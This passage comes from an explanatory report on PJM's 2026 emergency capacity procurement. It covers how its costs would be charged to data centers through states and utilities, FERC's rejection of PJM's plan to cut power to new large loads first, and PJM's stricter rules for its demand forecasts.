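The deadline and the ranking disadvantage some of the plants the administration prefers. A new nuclear plant is unlikely to open by June 2032, although owners could add capacity at existing ones. Gas projects can qualify if they have turbines and pipeline capacity, but batteries may rank above them because batteries take less time to build.

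The purchase would also not help keep old coal plants open. The Department of Energy warned in January that about 40 GW of capacity was at risk of closing by 2030. PJM's June paper excludes delayed retirements and plants that stay open under the department's emergency orders. That is reasonable for a program meant to add capacity, but closures could remove several times as much capacity as the purchase adds.

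### Can PJM do this only once?

Critics of government intervention worry that long guarantees for some plants will weaken the market for the rest. Every backstop plant must offer its capacity at $0 in the base auction until 2043. Together, the backstop plants' 6,831 MW equal 4.4 percent of PJM's requirement for 2028/2029. On the 2026/2027 demand curve, without the price collar, the price would have fallen to zero once supply exceeded the requirement by 4.5 percent. Once PJM has enough capacity again, an addition of this size could remove most of existing plants' auction revenue.

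Customers would benefit from the lower price, but LSEs would have to pay the backstop plants more to make up the difference. Owners without a guarantee might close their plants or ask for guarantees of their own. Developers might also stop building at the auction price and wait for another backstop.

PJM replies that the purchase is a one-time measure and that PJM is reviewing the whole market at the same time. It considered keeping the backstop plants and the large loads they serve out of the base auction. It rejected this because it expected the total cost to be about the same either way and did not want to create a separate market for large loads before finishing the review.

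A surplus also looks unlikely any time soon while PJM expects a shortfall of 50 to 60 GW. The more immediate risk is that the purchase is too small and the market review takes too long, which would put PJM under pressure to make a second purchase. PJM has already extended the price collar, which it had described as temporary, for two more years.

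## The request that data centers pay for the new plants

The signers wanted data centers to pay for the plants that PJM would buy in the backstop procurement. But PJM can charge only load-serving entities (LSEs), and the states decide which customers the LSEs charge. In September 2026, FERC objected to PJM's first method of dividing the cost, and a ruling on its second is due by late December.

### How the charge would reach a data center

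According to Latham & Watkins, the Statement would have PJM first charge LSEs with new data centers that have neither obtained their own new capacity nor agreed to cut demand, then divide any remaining cost among LSEs based on how much capacity each still lacks. Some cost would remain if PJM bought more capacity than those data centers needed, for example because plants had closed.

The states would then pass the charge on to the data centers through the rate classes that the governors promised.

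PJM cannot bypass the states because the Federal Power Act gives FERC control of wholesale sales and interstate transmission but leaves retail sales to the states. PJM's tariff therefore cannot set the price a data center pays its supplier. PJM's board wrote in July that state action would "be essential" (PJM).

FERC enforced this limit on 9 October, when it rejected PJM's plan to make utilities cut the demand of new data centers that lack their own power supply. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. But FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*, 2026). PJM needs the registry to work out where data centers are adding demand.

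### An example with two utility areas

Suppose PJM buys 1,000 MW of new capacity at $555 per MW-day when the base auction price is $325. LSEs pay the $230 difference, or about $84,000 a year per megawatt. Two utility areas, North and South, share the cost. Each has a peak demand of 5,000 MW and lacks 300 MW of the capacity its other customers need. For simplicity, each megawatt of demand in this example requires one megawatt of capacity.

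| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| New data center load | 1,000 MW | 400 MW |
| Part with its own supply or an agreement to cut demand | 400 MW | 200 MW |
| Step 1: charge for the uncovered part | 600 MW | 200 MW |
| Step 2: share of the remaining 200 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Total | 700 MW | 300 MW |
| Charge per year | $58.8 million | $25.2 million |

North has a large-load rate class, so its data centers pay the $50.4 million from the first step. The other $8.4 million covers a shortage that the data centers did not cause. If North spreads this $8.4 million over all customers, a household with 3 kW of peak demand pays about $5 a year.

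South has no such class and spreads the full $25.2 million across all its customers. The same household pays about $15 there, three times as much as in North, although South has far fewer new data centers. Without the rate class, the household in North would pay about $35.

If PJM bought its full target of 6,831 MW at these prices and spread the charge evenly over all customers, the household would pay roughly $12 a year. The amount would be considerably higher in the areas where most of the new data centers are.

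### PJM's July proposal

On 27 July, PJM's board chose a simpler allocation than the Statement's. PJM would set each area's share by its forecast load additions between summer 2026 and summer 2028, after subtracting new load that already had new supply. The board's version had no second step for LSEs that were short for other reasons. In the example, North would be responsible for 750 MW and South for 250 MW.

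These shares would stay fixed for the full 15 years. Utilities that supply themselves outside the base auction would pay nothing, because PJM excluded them from the procurement.

Within each area, the electric distributor (the company that owns the local wires) would assign the megawatts to customers. PJM would then charge the LSEs serving those customers. If a state regulator ordered a particular division of the megawatts, PJM would follow it. States could therefore direct the charge to the LSEs that serve data centers, in addition to setting retail rates.

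If the distributor assigned nothing, PJM would charge all load in the area, households included, in proportion to its use at peak times. This fallback would guarantee that the plants got paid, but households would help pay for them, which the governors had promised to prevent. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM told FERC the plan's success depended on states protecting their customers.

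PJM also offered two exemptions. One was for distributors whose rates the state does not regulate, such as many municipal utilities and cooperatives. To qualify, they had to show that they could not pass the cost on to their large customers, and they needed written support from the governor, their regulator and the customer concerned. The other was for areas with programs under state law to reduce peak demand.

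### FERC's objections and the October changes

Cost allocation was FERC's main concern when it suspended the plan on 29 September, according to Howland. The Department of Energy supported FERC's call for a revised plan in a filing announced on 8 October. In the department's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), Wright said it supported "having large electricity users pay for reliable new power generation". The department wanted a procurement that used accurate demand information, kept households and businesses from subsidizing large loads, and let those loads "build, bring, or buy" their own capacity.

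The department also suggested that PJM track whether each project opens or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the right customers pay. The filing, which *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called rare, did not change who has authority over retail rates. The department said that charging large users would lower electricity costs for Americans, but the charge itself would only keep a new cost off other customers' bills.

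PJM's amended plan of 29 October would divide the cost according to the growth in large loads from the actual summer peak of 2026 to the forecast for 2028/2029. Distributors would have to report how much of that growth is firm (PJM Inside Lines). The July method had measured growth from one forecast to another. Suppose PJM expected an area to have 500 MW of data centers in 2026 and 1,100 MW in 2028, but only 300 MW had opened by summer 2026. The July method would count 600 MW of growth, and the October method would count 800 MW if the projects were firm.

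These changes suggest that FERC doubted whether PJM's forecasts were a fair basis for 15 years of charges. The new method gives utilities a reason to leave out speculative projects, since their own areas would have to pay for them. Howland reported that utilities have already lowered their forecasts, which could shrink the purchase. If the data centers open anyway, PJM will have bought too little, and the shortage will raise prices for everyone in the base auction.

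PJM also reduced the collateral it wanted from LSEs. The July figure of $1.5 million per megawatt was more than an LSE would owe over the full term if the base auction price stayed at $325, since 15 years at $84,000 a year comes to about $1.26 million. Less collateral makes the plan cheaper for each LSE but increases the risk to the others in the procurement, which under the July rules would cover its share if it failed to pay.

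PJM also held departing LSEs to their charges and dropped the exemption for municipal utilities and cooperatives. Those whose rates are not set by a state commission would have to find their own way to charge data centers. PJM kept the exemption for programs that reduce peak demand but required a plan lasting at least five years. PJM's announcement does not mention the fallback that would charge all customers.

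### What the states have adopted

Several PJM states had approved special rates for large loads before the governors made their promise. The terms vary, but regulators designed the rates mainly to stop other customers from paying for equipment that a data center requests and then doesn't use.

Ohio's utility commission approved AEP Ohio's data center rates in July 2025. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity demand they sign up for, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years for demand to build up. Developers must show that they can afford this, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

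In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a rate class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, starting in January 2027. These customers sign up for 14 years and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for transmission and local wires, and at least 60 percent for generation.

In February 2025, Indiana regulators approved Indiana Michigan Power's terms for new loads of at least 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across a company's sites. Contracts run for 12 years after a build-up period of up to five years. Customers pay for at least 80 percent of their contracted demand and owe a fee if they leave early.

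Virginia's class comes closest to the governors' promise because its minimum payments include generation. AEP Ohio owns wires but does not supply the power for most large customers, so its minimum payments cover the grid rather than power plants. Indiana Michigan Power has long supplied itself outside the base auction and would owe nothing for the backstop as long as it keeps doing so.

Regulators approved all three before PJM had designed the backstop, and the contract lengths don't match the backstop payments, which run until May 2043. A data center that signs in 2027 could leave after 12 years in Ohio (2039) or 14 years in Virginia (2041). Unless regulators add a separate charge, other customers could have to pay for the remaining years.

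Other states had acted earlier. Maryland passed a law in 2025 that requires utilities to propose separate rates for large loads. Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model tariff that November, but utilities would not have to adopt it. It is unclear how many of the 13 states had rules ready for the backstop charge itself by December 2026. In July, PJM still saw a need to plan for states that had none.

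In *What PJM States Can Do to Ensure Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, the research group RMI recommends that states agree on common principles for these rates, arguing that this could reduce the costs that data centers shift to other customers. Common terms would also make it harder for a developer to pick the state with the weakest rules. But the governors promised only to act within their own states.

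### Costs that households would still pay

Even if every state passed the backstop charge on to data centers, households would still pay other costs that data centers cause. The largest is the higher price in the base auction. The market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centers, about eleven times the $0.57 billion a year that LSEs would pay for the full backstop at the same price.

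The backstop plants would also earn much of their income in the base auction, which all customers pay for. At a price of $325, the 3 kW household would pay roughly $18 a year toward that income if PJM spread the cost evenly. In return, the household would get a more reliable supply, and enough new plants could eventually lower the auction price.

To limit this effect in later auctions, PJM's board told staff in July to leave new large loads out of the demand for 2029/2030 and later years until those loads brought enough new capacity to cover their needs. The instruction applied only to growth beyond the 2028/2029 forecast, so data centers already in that forecast would continue to raise prices.

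#### Transmission lines

The Statement's cost clause covers power plants but not the transmission lines that data centers also need. In March, FERC separately ended a PJM exemption that had arguably spared areas with large loads from paying for some transmission projects they used heavily (Climate Solutions Law (2026)). A federal appeals court had found that the exemption violated the principle that those who cause a cost should pay it.

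In June, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to show that their rules for large loads were adequate or propose new ones. According to the law firm White & Case, the orders cover how these customers connect to the grid and pay for upgrades and transmission service. But consumer advocates from five states said FERC had failed to address who should pay for the upgrades in PJM, according to Howland (2026), *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

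#### Data centers that never open

A canceled data center would leave behind its share of a 15-year commitment. The June draft in PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) listed three ways to reassign it:

- The distributor could leave it with the original LSE or give it to another, depending on state rules.
- If it did neither, PJM would divide the share among the other LSEs in the area that were already paying for large loads.
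- If the distributor had never assigned the costs to large loads, PJM would spread them over all customers in the area.

In the example, suppose North's data centers cancel 300 of their 600 uncovered megawatts after PJM has bought the capacity. If the remaining data centers take over the canceled share of the cost, their charge doubles to about $168,000 per megawatt a year, and some of them might leave too. An exit fee large enough to cover the canceled share would prevent this, but a fee based only on the cost of local wires might not.

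Cancellations would also reduce demand in the base auction. If the price there fell to the $175 floor, the backstop charge would rise from $230 to $380 per MW-day, even though customers would need the plants less.

#### Customers who change supplier

In states with retail competition, such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, a data center can switch suppliers. Under PJM's design, the new supplier would then receive the charge if the distributor had assigned the megawatts to the data center itself. PJM compared this with its existing process for ordinary capacity costs, in which each customer has a share based on its peak demand. Without such an assignment, the data center's share would already be part of what everyone in the area pays, and switching suppliers would make little difference.

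### Who should pay?

Technology companies, utilities and consumer advocates mostly agree that data centers should pay for the plants they need. They disagree about how to measure that need and who should bear the risk if a forecast is wrong.

#### Technology companies

CBS News described the January agreement as a call for technology companies to "foot the bill" for new plants. The companies that joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge have since agreed to do so for their own data centers. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM's board considered its allocation consistent with ratepayer principles that data centers, the White House and the governors had endorsed.

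Data center companies that support the principle have sometimes opposed particular rates. In Ohio, they objected that AEP Ohio's tariff singled out their industry, and proposed different terms. In Indiana, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined a settlement, approved by regulators, that applies the same rules to any sufficiently large customer. The companies reasonably argue that a factory using 100 MW needs as much capacity as a data center of that size. But nearly all of the recent growth in PJM's forecast came from data centers, so a rule for all large loads would still charge mostly data center companies.

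The pledge is also voluntary, but a state rate class would bind developers who never signed it. Companies that intend to pay anyway would benefit from such a rule because their competitors would have to pay too.

#### Utilities and other LSEs

A load-serving entity (LSE) would owe PJM the backstop charge whether or not its data centers paid, so collateral and forecasts mattered a great deal to utilities. Howland reported in November that the consultancy ICF had concluded that the October changes reduced the risks for utilities.

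PJM's board rejected the voluntary subscription plan, which had won more than two-thirds of the members' sector-weighted vote. Under the plan, an LSE could not have received a share it had not requested. But if too few LSEs had subscribed, the shortage would also have affected the customers of those that did.

#### Consumer advocates

The Joint Consumer Advocates criticized an early version of PJM's design from March. They expected PJM to divide the cost among load-serving entities (LSEs) or zones "regardless of whether the LSE or zone serves data centers". They also warned that PJM might buy too much, leaving existing customers to pay for plants that no one needed.

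PJM's later versions partly answer the first objection, because an area without new large loads would have no share. They do not fully protect households in areas with many data centers, where protection also depends on what the state does. In June, Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, the Citizens Utility Board of Illinois and a group of industrial customers wrote to PJM's board about how to prepare states for this task.

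The risk of buying too much has fallen along with PJM's target. The American Clean Power Association had also wanted PJM to count only demand it could verify, according to comments PJM (2026) published in February. That would protect customers from paying for supply bought for data centers that never open. The association took this position even though some of the clean energy companies it represents could profit from a larger purchase.

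## Data centers that bring their own power or agree to be cut off first

Under the Statement, a data center could avoid the charge for backstop plants by securing its own new capacity or agreeing to cut demand. PJM proposed a reliability rule based on the same choice. From June 2027, new large loads without enough new capacity would have had to cut their demand before other customers did. FERC rejected the plan on 9 October 2026. Data centers can still do either voluntarily, but PJM has no general rule for those that do neither.

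### How each exemption eases a shortage

A data center that brings new capacity adds supply along with its demand. PJM counts 79 percent of a gas turbine's rated output as capacity, so covering a 1,000 MW load takes turbines rated at about 1,270 MW.

The capacity also has to be new. If a technology company contracts to buy power from an existing nuclear plant, the region gains a data center but no supply, and other customers have to replace that power.

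A data center that agrees to cut its demand reduces the amount of capacity PJM needs. If a 1,000 MW data center reliably drops to 200 MW when supply is tightest, it needs capacity for only 200 MW, and this arrangement can be ready long before a new power plant. But the data center still uses 1,000 MW the rest of the year, so it can raise the price of energy.

### The board's January plan

PJM's board took up both options in its letter of 16 January. It encouraged large loads, states and load-serving entities (LSEs) to "bring your own new generation", and offered large new power plants a faster route to a grid connection. Bringing generation was voluntary, but if an LSE's new large loads needed more than the new generation it could show, the excess would fall under "connect and manage". The data centers could connect immediately, but they would have to cut demand before PJM called on demand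 response, in which it pays customers to use less in a shortage.

The board credited the idea to the Joint Consumer Advocates and to a group of state legislators working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organization. PJM gave two reasons for cutting off data centers before calling on demand response customers, who are paid to reduce their electricity use. Calling on those customers much more often would disrupt the demand response business, and the risk of being cut off would give new data centers a reason to secure capacity.

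The board expected cuts to be infrequent and to last only a limited number of hours a year. That was plausible for the first few years, but PJM forecasts a shortfall of 50 to 60 GW within a decade, which would make the cuts longer and more frequent.

### The order of events in a shortage

Grid operators in North America use three levels of energy emergency alert, with level 3 the most serious. The table shows where in the sequence of emergency steps the cuts to new large loads would have come, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). The steps within levels 2 and 3 are not necessarily in order.

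| Alert level | What PJM would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tell utilities to cut demand from new large loads without enough new capacity, then call on paid customers for "pre-emergency" cuts |
| 2 | Call on paid customers for emergency cuts, ask for voluntary cuts, and order plants to produce as much as they can |
| 2 or 3 | Cut nonessential use in buildings |
| 3 | Call for emergency use of backup generators, lower the voltage, and disconnect customers |

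PJM would tell each electric distributor how many megawatts to cut, and the distributor would choose which customers had to reduce their demand under a state-approved plan. If an area had 900 MW of new data centers that had together brought 500 MW of new capacity, PJM could ask the distributor for a cut of up to 400 MW. The state could direct the whole cut to the data centers that had brought no new capacity, but PJM could not require this.

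A data center with backup generators could switch to them and keep running. This has the same effect on the grid as shutting down, because the data center stops drawing power from the grid either way.

In July, the board added payment for these cuts. Distributors would pay large loads a FERC-approved rate for verifiable reductions. PJM left state authorities to decide which customers would fund the payments and whether to exclude some data centers from receiving them. Unless a state prevented it, households could have paid data centers to relieve a shortage that the data centers had largely caused.

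### Why these data centers would still pay for capacity

In January the board defended charging data centers for capacity even though their supply would be cut first. It said supply was so short that leaving these loads out of the capacity market would probably not bring the price down from the top of the demand curve. The data centers would stop paying, and everyone else would pay more.

Suppose new data centers account for 5,000 MW of the capacity requirement that LSEs share in 2028/2029. If those data centers paid nothing while PJM bought the same capacity at the same capped price, other customers' capacity costs would rise by about 3.6 percent. For the household with 3 kW of peak demand, the increase would be about $13 a year.

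The board planned to leave further growth in uncovered large loads out of auction demand from 2029/2030. In July, it described this as an adjustment "for load forecasting purposes only", which suggests that the data centers would still have paid a share of whatever PJM bought. The change would have mattered more from the 2030/2031 auction, the first without the price cap, when additional demand could again push the price well above $325.

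### From connect and manage to the August filing

The board originally wanted new rules in place by the end of 2026 and hoped that PJM's members would agree on them. A task force met five times between March and May without settling the matter. On 19 May, the board moved the subject into the accelerated consultation on the backstop procurement. The members held advisory votes on 11 proposals on 30 June, and none won two-thirds support.

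As in January, the board made the decision. On 27 July, it chose a mandatory version and renamed it Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS), partly because the plan dealt with supply during shortages rather than with connecting data centers. In a 13 August filing, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve the service, a registry of large loads, and rules on what counted as new capacity. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* summarized the bargain as letting large users start operating before they had secured enough capacity, provided they accepted possible cuts to the uncovered part of their demand.

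The main terms were:

- The service would cover loads of 50 MW or more that started up after 1 June 2027, and later expansions that took a smaller site over that size. Affiliated facilities within a mile of each other would count as one site, so a developer could not avoid the rule by dividing a campus into smaller parts.
- New capacity had to be available for at least ten years and would not count until PJM had accepted it in a capacity auction. A data center that covered only part of its needs would face cuts only for the rest. Capacity assigned to it from the backstop procurement would also count.
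- PJM could order cuts only in delivery years with a capacity shortfall, and only when supply might be too low to maintain reserves or keep the grid stable.
- Areas where utilities supply themselves outside the base auction would be exempt.

PJM argued that FERC had already accepted a similar arrangement at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. There, very large loads can take interruptible service until they have enough generation or the necessary grid upgrades. PJM also agreed in advance that FERC could modify the proposal or accept only parts of it.

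### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC rejected the plan three days before PJM wanted the new rules to take effect. Howland reported that FERC objected that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate against new large loads. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves "any other sale" to the states alone, "most notably any retail sale", according to a Hill report excerpted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

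PJM had expected this objection and called the plan "cooperative federalism", because PJM would set only the number of megawatts and the states would decide whose supply to cut. But the plan still defined a class of retail customers and required distributors to run a service for them, with compensation at a federal rate. That is probably why leaving the final choice to the states did not satisfy FERC.

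FERC accepted only the definition of a large load and the registry, which Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) calls "two small pieces." It rejected the rules for bringing new capacity. PJM had told FERC that it could not adjust auction demand without those rules, so the adjustment for 2029/2030 failed too. In November, the market monitor and consumer advocates requested a change to the forecast that would have a similar effect to the adjustment.

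### The arguments over cutting data centers first

#### Existing customers

The market monitor wanted PJM to go further and refuse to connect a large data center until the grid had enough capacity and transmission to serve it. It argued that PJM owes every customer reliable service, and that connecting data centers without enough supply would make service worse for everyone else. According to New York's grid reliability council (NYSRC, 2026), the monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM had the authority to make data centers wait, and asked it to order PJM to write this into its tariff.

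FERC denied the complaint in March because the monitor had not proved that PJM's tariff was unreasonable or that PJM had broken its rules. FERC acknowledged that the monitor had raised "very important issues", according to RTO Insider.

The monitor's approach would protect households better. A data center that has to wait can neither cause a blackout nor raise the auction price, provided PJM also leaves it out of the forecast. Connect and manage reduces the risk of blackouts but, in its January form, did nothing about prices. But waiting could delay data centers for years, and the administration and most of the governors wanted them built. The consumer advocates proposed a compromise in which data centers could open on time but households would not be the first to lose power.

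#### Data center companies

The cutoff date is hard to justify to data center companies. A 200 MW data center that opened in May 2027 would keep its normal service, while an identical one that opened that July would face power cuts first, even though both would use the same amount of power during a heat wave and add to the shortage.

PJM replied that new large loads were a separate class of customer because of their size and how quickly they were arriving. In an order that PJM cited, FERC noted that data centers accounted for 30 of the 32 GW of growth that PJM had forecast from 2024 to 2030. PJM also pointed out that a data center could avoid cuts by bringing its own capacity. That is a good answer for a company with several years to plan, but less convincing for one opening a data center in 2028, because turbines have long waiting lists and there may be little new capacity to buy. Such a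 company would pay for capacity like everyone else but get less reliable service.

Data center companies need reliable power because many of their customers expect computing services to run without interruption. Backup generators can cover a short outage, but using them regularly would leave less protection if one failed. Data center representatives told PJM that they needed clear rules before they could finalize contracts for new plants. Under FERC's decision, the companies avoid mandatory power cuts but still lack those rules.

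#### Diesel generators

Most backup generators at data centers burn diesel, and their exhaust pollutes the air nearby. Summer power shortages tend to come on hot days, when smog is often already bad. Environmental groups therefore see a large difference between a data center that pauses its work and one that switches to diesel, although PJM would have treated the two alike.

PJM's emergency steps call for general use of backup generators only at level 3, but IRAS would have let new data centers use theirs at level 1. The generators would therefore have run more often than if PJM had kept them for the worst emergencies. Running them a few hours a year would add little pollution across the region, but it could add a considerable amount in places with many data centers, such as northern Virginia. The registry would record each site's backup generators and fuel, so states could use it to limit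 diesel use or favor batteries.

Environmental groups had reason to support the basic idea, as the Natural Resources Defense Council's role shows, because cutting demand for a few hours can reduce the need for new gas plants. States could keep that benefit by giving credit only to data centers that actually reduce their computing or use cleaner backup power.

### What remains of the exemption

Data centers can still agree to cut their demand despite FERC's decision. The Statement offers an exemption to those that volunteer, whereas IRAS would have applied to every new large load without enough capacity. Under the July design for the backstop procurement, PJM would also subtract committed demand cuts from the amount it buys. The exemption is therefore still useful, but PJM has no standard agreement that would let data centers across the region claim it.

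Data centers that share a site with a power plant already have one option in outline. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new transmission services to customers who can limit how much power these sites draw from the grid. National Law Review reported that FERC later largely upheld the order. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, one of these services, called non-firm, carries no charge for generation capacity because PJM does not have to plan for that demand. In return, the data center can use the grid only when there is spare transmission capacity and no emergency, and it must have equipment that limits its use automatically.

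PJM said in August that it would propose terms for other large loads willing to limit their use. White & Case noted that FERC's June orders had told grid operators to consider such services. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, in its November response, proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. A voluntary service would be easier to defend than IRAS, since customers would choose it and PJM would not have to single out new data centers.

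The states can act without waiting for FERC. A utility commission could offer data centers a lower rate or an earlier connection in exchange for accepting power cuts, and decide whether diesel backup qualifies. In its August filing, PJM mentioned planned workshops led by Virginia's utility commission and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, and offered to help develop model rates. The region's incoming leaders, who campaigned on affordable energy and limits on data centers, will help write the rules on power cuts, according to *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026).

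Even without PJM's rejected rules, a data center can reduce its share of the backstop charge by bringing new capacity. By July 2026, 38 data center companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised to bring new capacity by joining the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. But if their data centers open before their plants do, PJM has no special rule for cutting off those data centers before other customers in the meantime.

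## The requests for stricter demand forecasts and faster grid connections

The signers also wanted PJM to count fewer speculative data centers in its demand forecast and to study new power plants within 150 days. PJM tightened its forecasting rules in June 2026. By autumn, utilities had lowered their estimates so much that the backstop procurement might shrink by more than 90 percent. PJM also designed a fast track for power plants, which takes about ten months and admits at most ten large projects a year.

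### How a data center enters the forecast

PJM has a queue for new power plants but none for new customers. A data center developer applies to the local utility, which tells PJM how much demand to expect. PJM invites large load requests in July, utilities present them in September, and PJM publishes its forecast in January (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026).

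In its forecast, PJM normally assumes that a data center will use 70 percent of the power it has reserved, unless the utility has evidence for a different figure. If the utility does not say how quickly demand will grow, PJM spreads the growth over three years. A data center that reserves 600 MW would therefore add perhaps 140 MW to the forecast in its first year and 420 MW by its third.

The forecast peak determines the reliability requirement, which sets the position of the demand curve in the base auction. Because PJM buys capacity for all LSEs, a utility in Ohio that overestimates demand from its data centers can raise the capacity price for households in New Jersey. PJM also uses the forecast to decide which transmission lines the region needs, according to its *Planning* page.

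### One project, several requests

Developers sometimes apply to several utilities while they look for a site, creating what the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls "ghost projects". Suppose a developer applies to three utilities in PJM for one 600 MW data center. If all three pass the request on and PJM accepts it each time, the forecast will eventually include 1,260 MW instead of 420 MW. At the factor PJM used for 2027/2028, the extra 840 MW would raise the reliability requirement by about 780 MW.

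The effect on the price depends on supply. On the 2026/2027 demand curve, the price fell from the cap to the floor over about 1,600 MW. An error of 780 MW on that part of the curve would raise the price by roughly $70 per MW-day, or about $3.4 billion a year across PJM. The household with 3 kW of peak demand would pay about $77 more. If the price is already at the cap, the same error doesn't raise customers' costs in the auction, but it increases the reported shortfall by 780 MW.

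### Which projects count

The signers wanted PJM to count a new large load only if the customer had made a firm commitment, such as a signed service agreement or collateral. PJM was already moving in this direction. For the January 2026 forecast, it classified projects as "firm" if they had a service or construction agreement and "non-firm" if they did not. Mooney (2025) told a PJM committee in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* that only firm projects could affect the capacity auctions. For many utilities, PJM counted no non-firm demand before 2030 and cut the amounts requested for later years by half or more.

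Utilities still used different standards for firm projects. Exelon's firm projects had both a construction agreement and a deposit, while some other utilities counted projects that had a contract or were already under construction. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, criticized these "widely varying standards" in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025). It also complained that the utilities' combined requests far exceeded recent national forecasts of data center growth.

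PJM's board ordered stricter rules in its January letter. To affect an auction, a project now needs a service or construction agreement and a financial commitment that PJM can verify, such as collateral, a large investment in infrastructure or a long-term power contract. This test is at least as strict as the one the signers wanted. But a contract with an existing plant also counts, even though it adds no new supply, because the test measures whether the data center is likely to open.

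PJM's *Manual 19* (2026) presentation from June sets out the other checks:

- Utilities must ask customers without a signed agreement whether they have applied elsewhere, inside or outside PJM. If a customer has applied at two sites for one data center, PJM can count half at each, or more at the site where work has progressed further. If the utility reports a possible duplicate but not its size, PJM removes the request.
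- State regulators must have a chance to comment before a utility submits its request. They can decline, and PJM treats silence as a refusal.
- An outside consultant makes its own forecast. If a utility's total is above the consultant's range, PJM discards it and relies on the other estimates. If the total is below the range, the utility can keep its lower number.

The duplicate check relies on developers to tell their utilities the truth. It also misses a developer who has signed agreements at two sites for one data center, though the developer would have to commit money to both. The consultant's forecast is a better safeguard because it does not depend on any one application. PJM hired Charles River Associates (2026), which also runs its matchmaking program, to combine data on individual projects with estimates of the whole market.

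Because utilities can keep a low estimate, PJM's rules do less to prevent them from reporting too little demand than to prevent exaggeration.

### The cuts of January and autumn 2026

On 14 January 2026, two days before the White House event, PJM cut its forecast of peak demand for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6 percent, and for summer 2027 by about 4,000 MW. Utility Dive reported that this reduced the 2027/2028 shortfall to about 2.6 GW, so the 6.6 GW figure that had alarmed the governors was out of date when they signed.

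Stricter vetting of data centers was the largest cause of PJM's lower demand forecast, but lower projections for the economy and electric vehicles also contributed. PJM's Stu Bresler had said in December that the forecast would be "appreciably lower". According to E&E News' *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US*, PJM wanted more evidence of how quickly developers could build data centers while chips and electronics were scarce.

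PJM raised its long-term forecast of annual demand growth from 3.1 to 3.6 percent, which would bring demand to about 222 GW by 2036. It had moved much of the growth to later years rather than concluding that data centers would not come.

Utilities cut their forecasts again in autumn, which led Jefferies to estimate that the backstop target could fall from about 6,800 MW to 630 MW, as Howland reported. If lower forecasts explain the whole difference, utilities removed roughly 6,700 MW of expected peak demand. That equals about 9,600 MW of data center connections if data centers use 70 percent of their connection capacity.

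The new commitment test probably explains part of the cut, since the September requests were the first under the June rules. The prospect of backstop charges also gave utilities a reason to be careful. In April, Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* predicted that forecasts might become more conservative "once these financial commitments carry real costs". Some developers may also have delayed or canceled projects. These causes are hard to separate, but the difference matters because removing a duplicate request makes the forecast more accurate, while leaving out a real data center to avoid a charge makes it less accurate.

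### Was there an emergency?

If Jefferies is right, most of the shortfall from the July 2026 auction disappeared without anyone building a power plant. That weakens the case for a very large emergency purchase, but customers would not necessarily have paid less in July. With a shortfall of 630 MW, PJM would have secured 99.6 percent of its requirement, and on a demand curve like the one for 2026/2027, the price stays at the cap until supply reaches about 100.3 percent.

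A larger cut in the forecast would lower the price. The market monitor found that forecasts of unbuilt data centers raised the price in the December 2025 auction by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised it by 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The association's headline gives the cost of the unbuilt data centers as $47 billion over three years, but that appears to be the total value of the three auctions. The monitor's estimate of the cost was $21.3 billion.

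Reliability could still become a serious problem later in the decade. In a September study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, Synapse Energy Economics used PJM's January forecast and found that PJM would miss its reliability standard every year from 2027 to 2030. Synapse projected 0.59 days with power shortages in 2030, almost six times the standard of 0.1. Without new data centers, PJM would meet the standard. The study came out before Jefferies' estimate, so its results for the next few years may be too pessimistic.

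The governors were right that PJM was heading for a shortage if the data centers opened on schedule, but the December auction made the shortage look closer than it was. PJM's demand forecast for 2030 has risen from 158 GW in 2023 to 183 GW in 2026, according to FactSet, despite a few lower estimates for 2028.

PJM plans to publish its next official forecast in January 2027, after considering the utilities' requests and the consultant's findings. The base auction is scheduled for December, a month earlier, and PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page still lists the January 2026 report as the latest. If PJM uses that report's forecast for the auction and then lowers it a month later, as it did the year before, it will again have reported a shortfall based on demand it no longer expects. The monitor and consumer advocates therefore have a reasonable case for postponing the auction, although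 they want PJM to remove data centers from the forecast rather than just update it.

### Why power plants had to wait

A developer who wants to connect a power plant applies to PJM. PJM studies whether the grid can carry the plant's output, which lines or substations need upgrades, and how much the developer must pay. It used to study projects largely in the order they arrived. If one developer withdrew, the costs for those behind it could change, and PJM had to repeat some of its studies.

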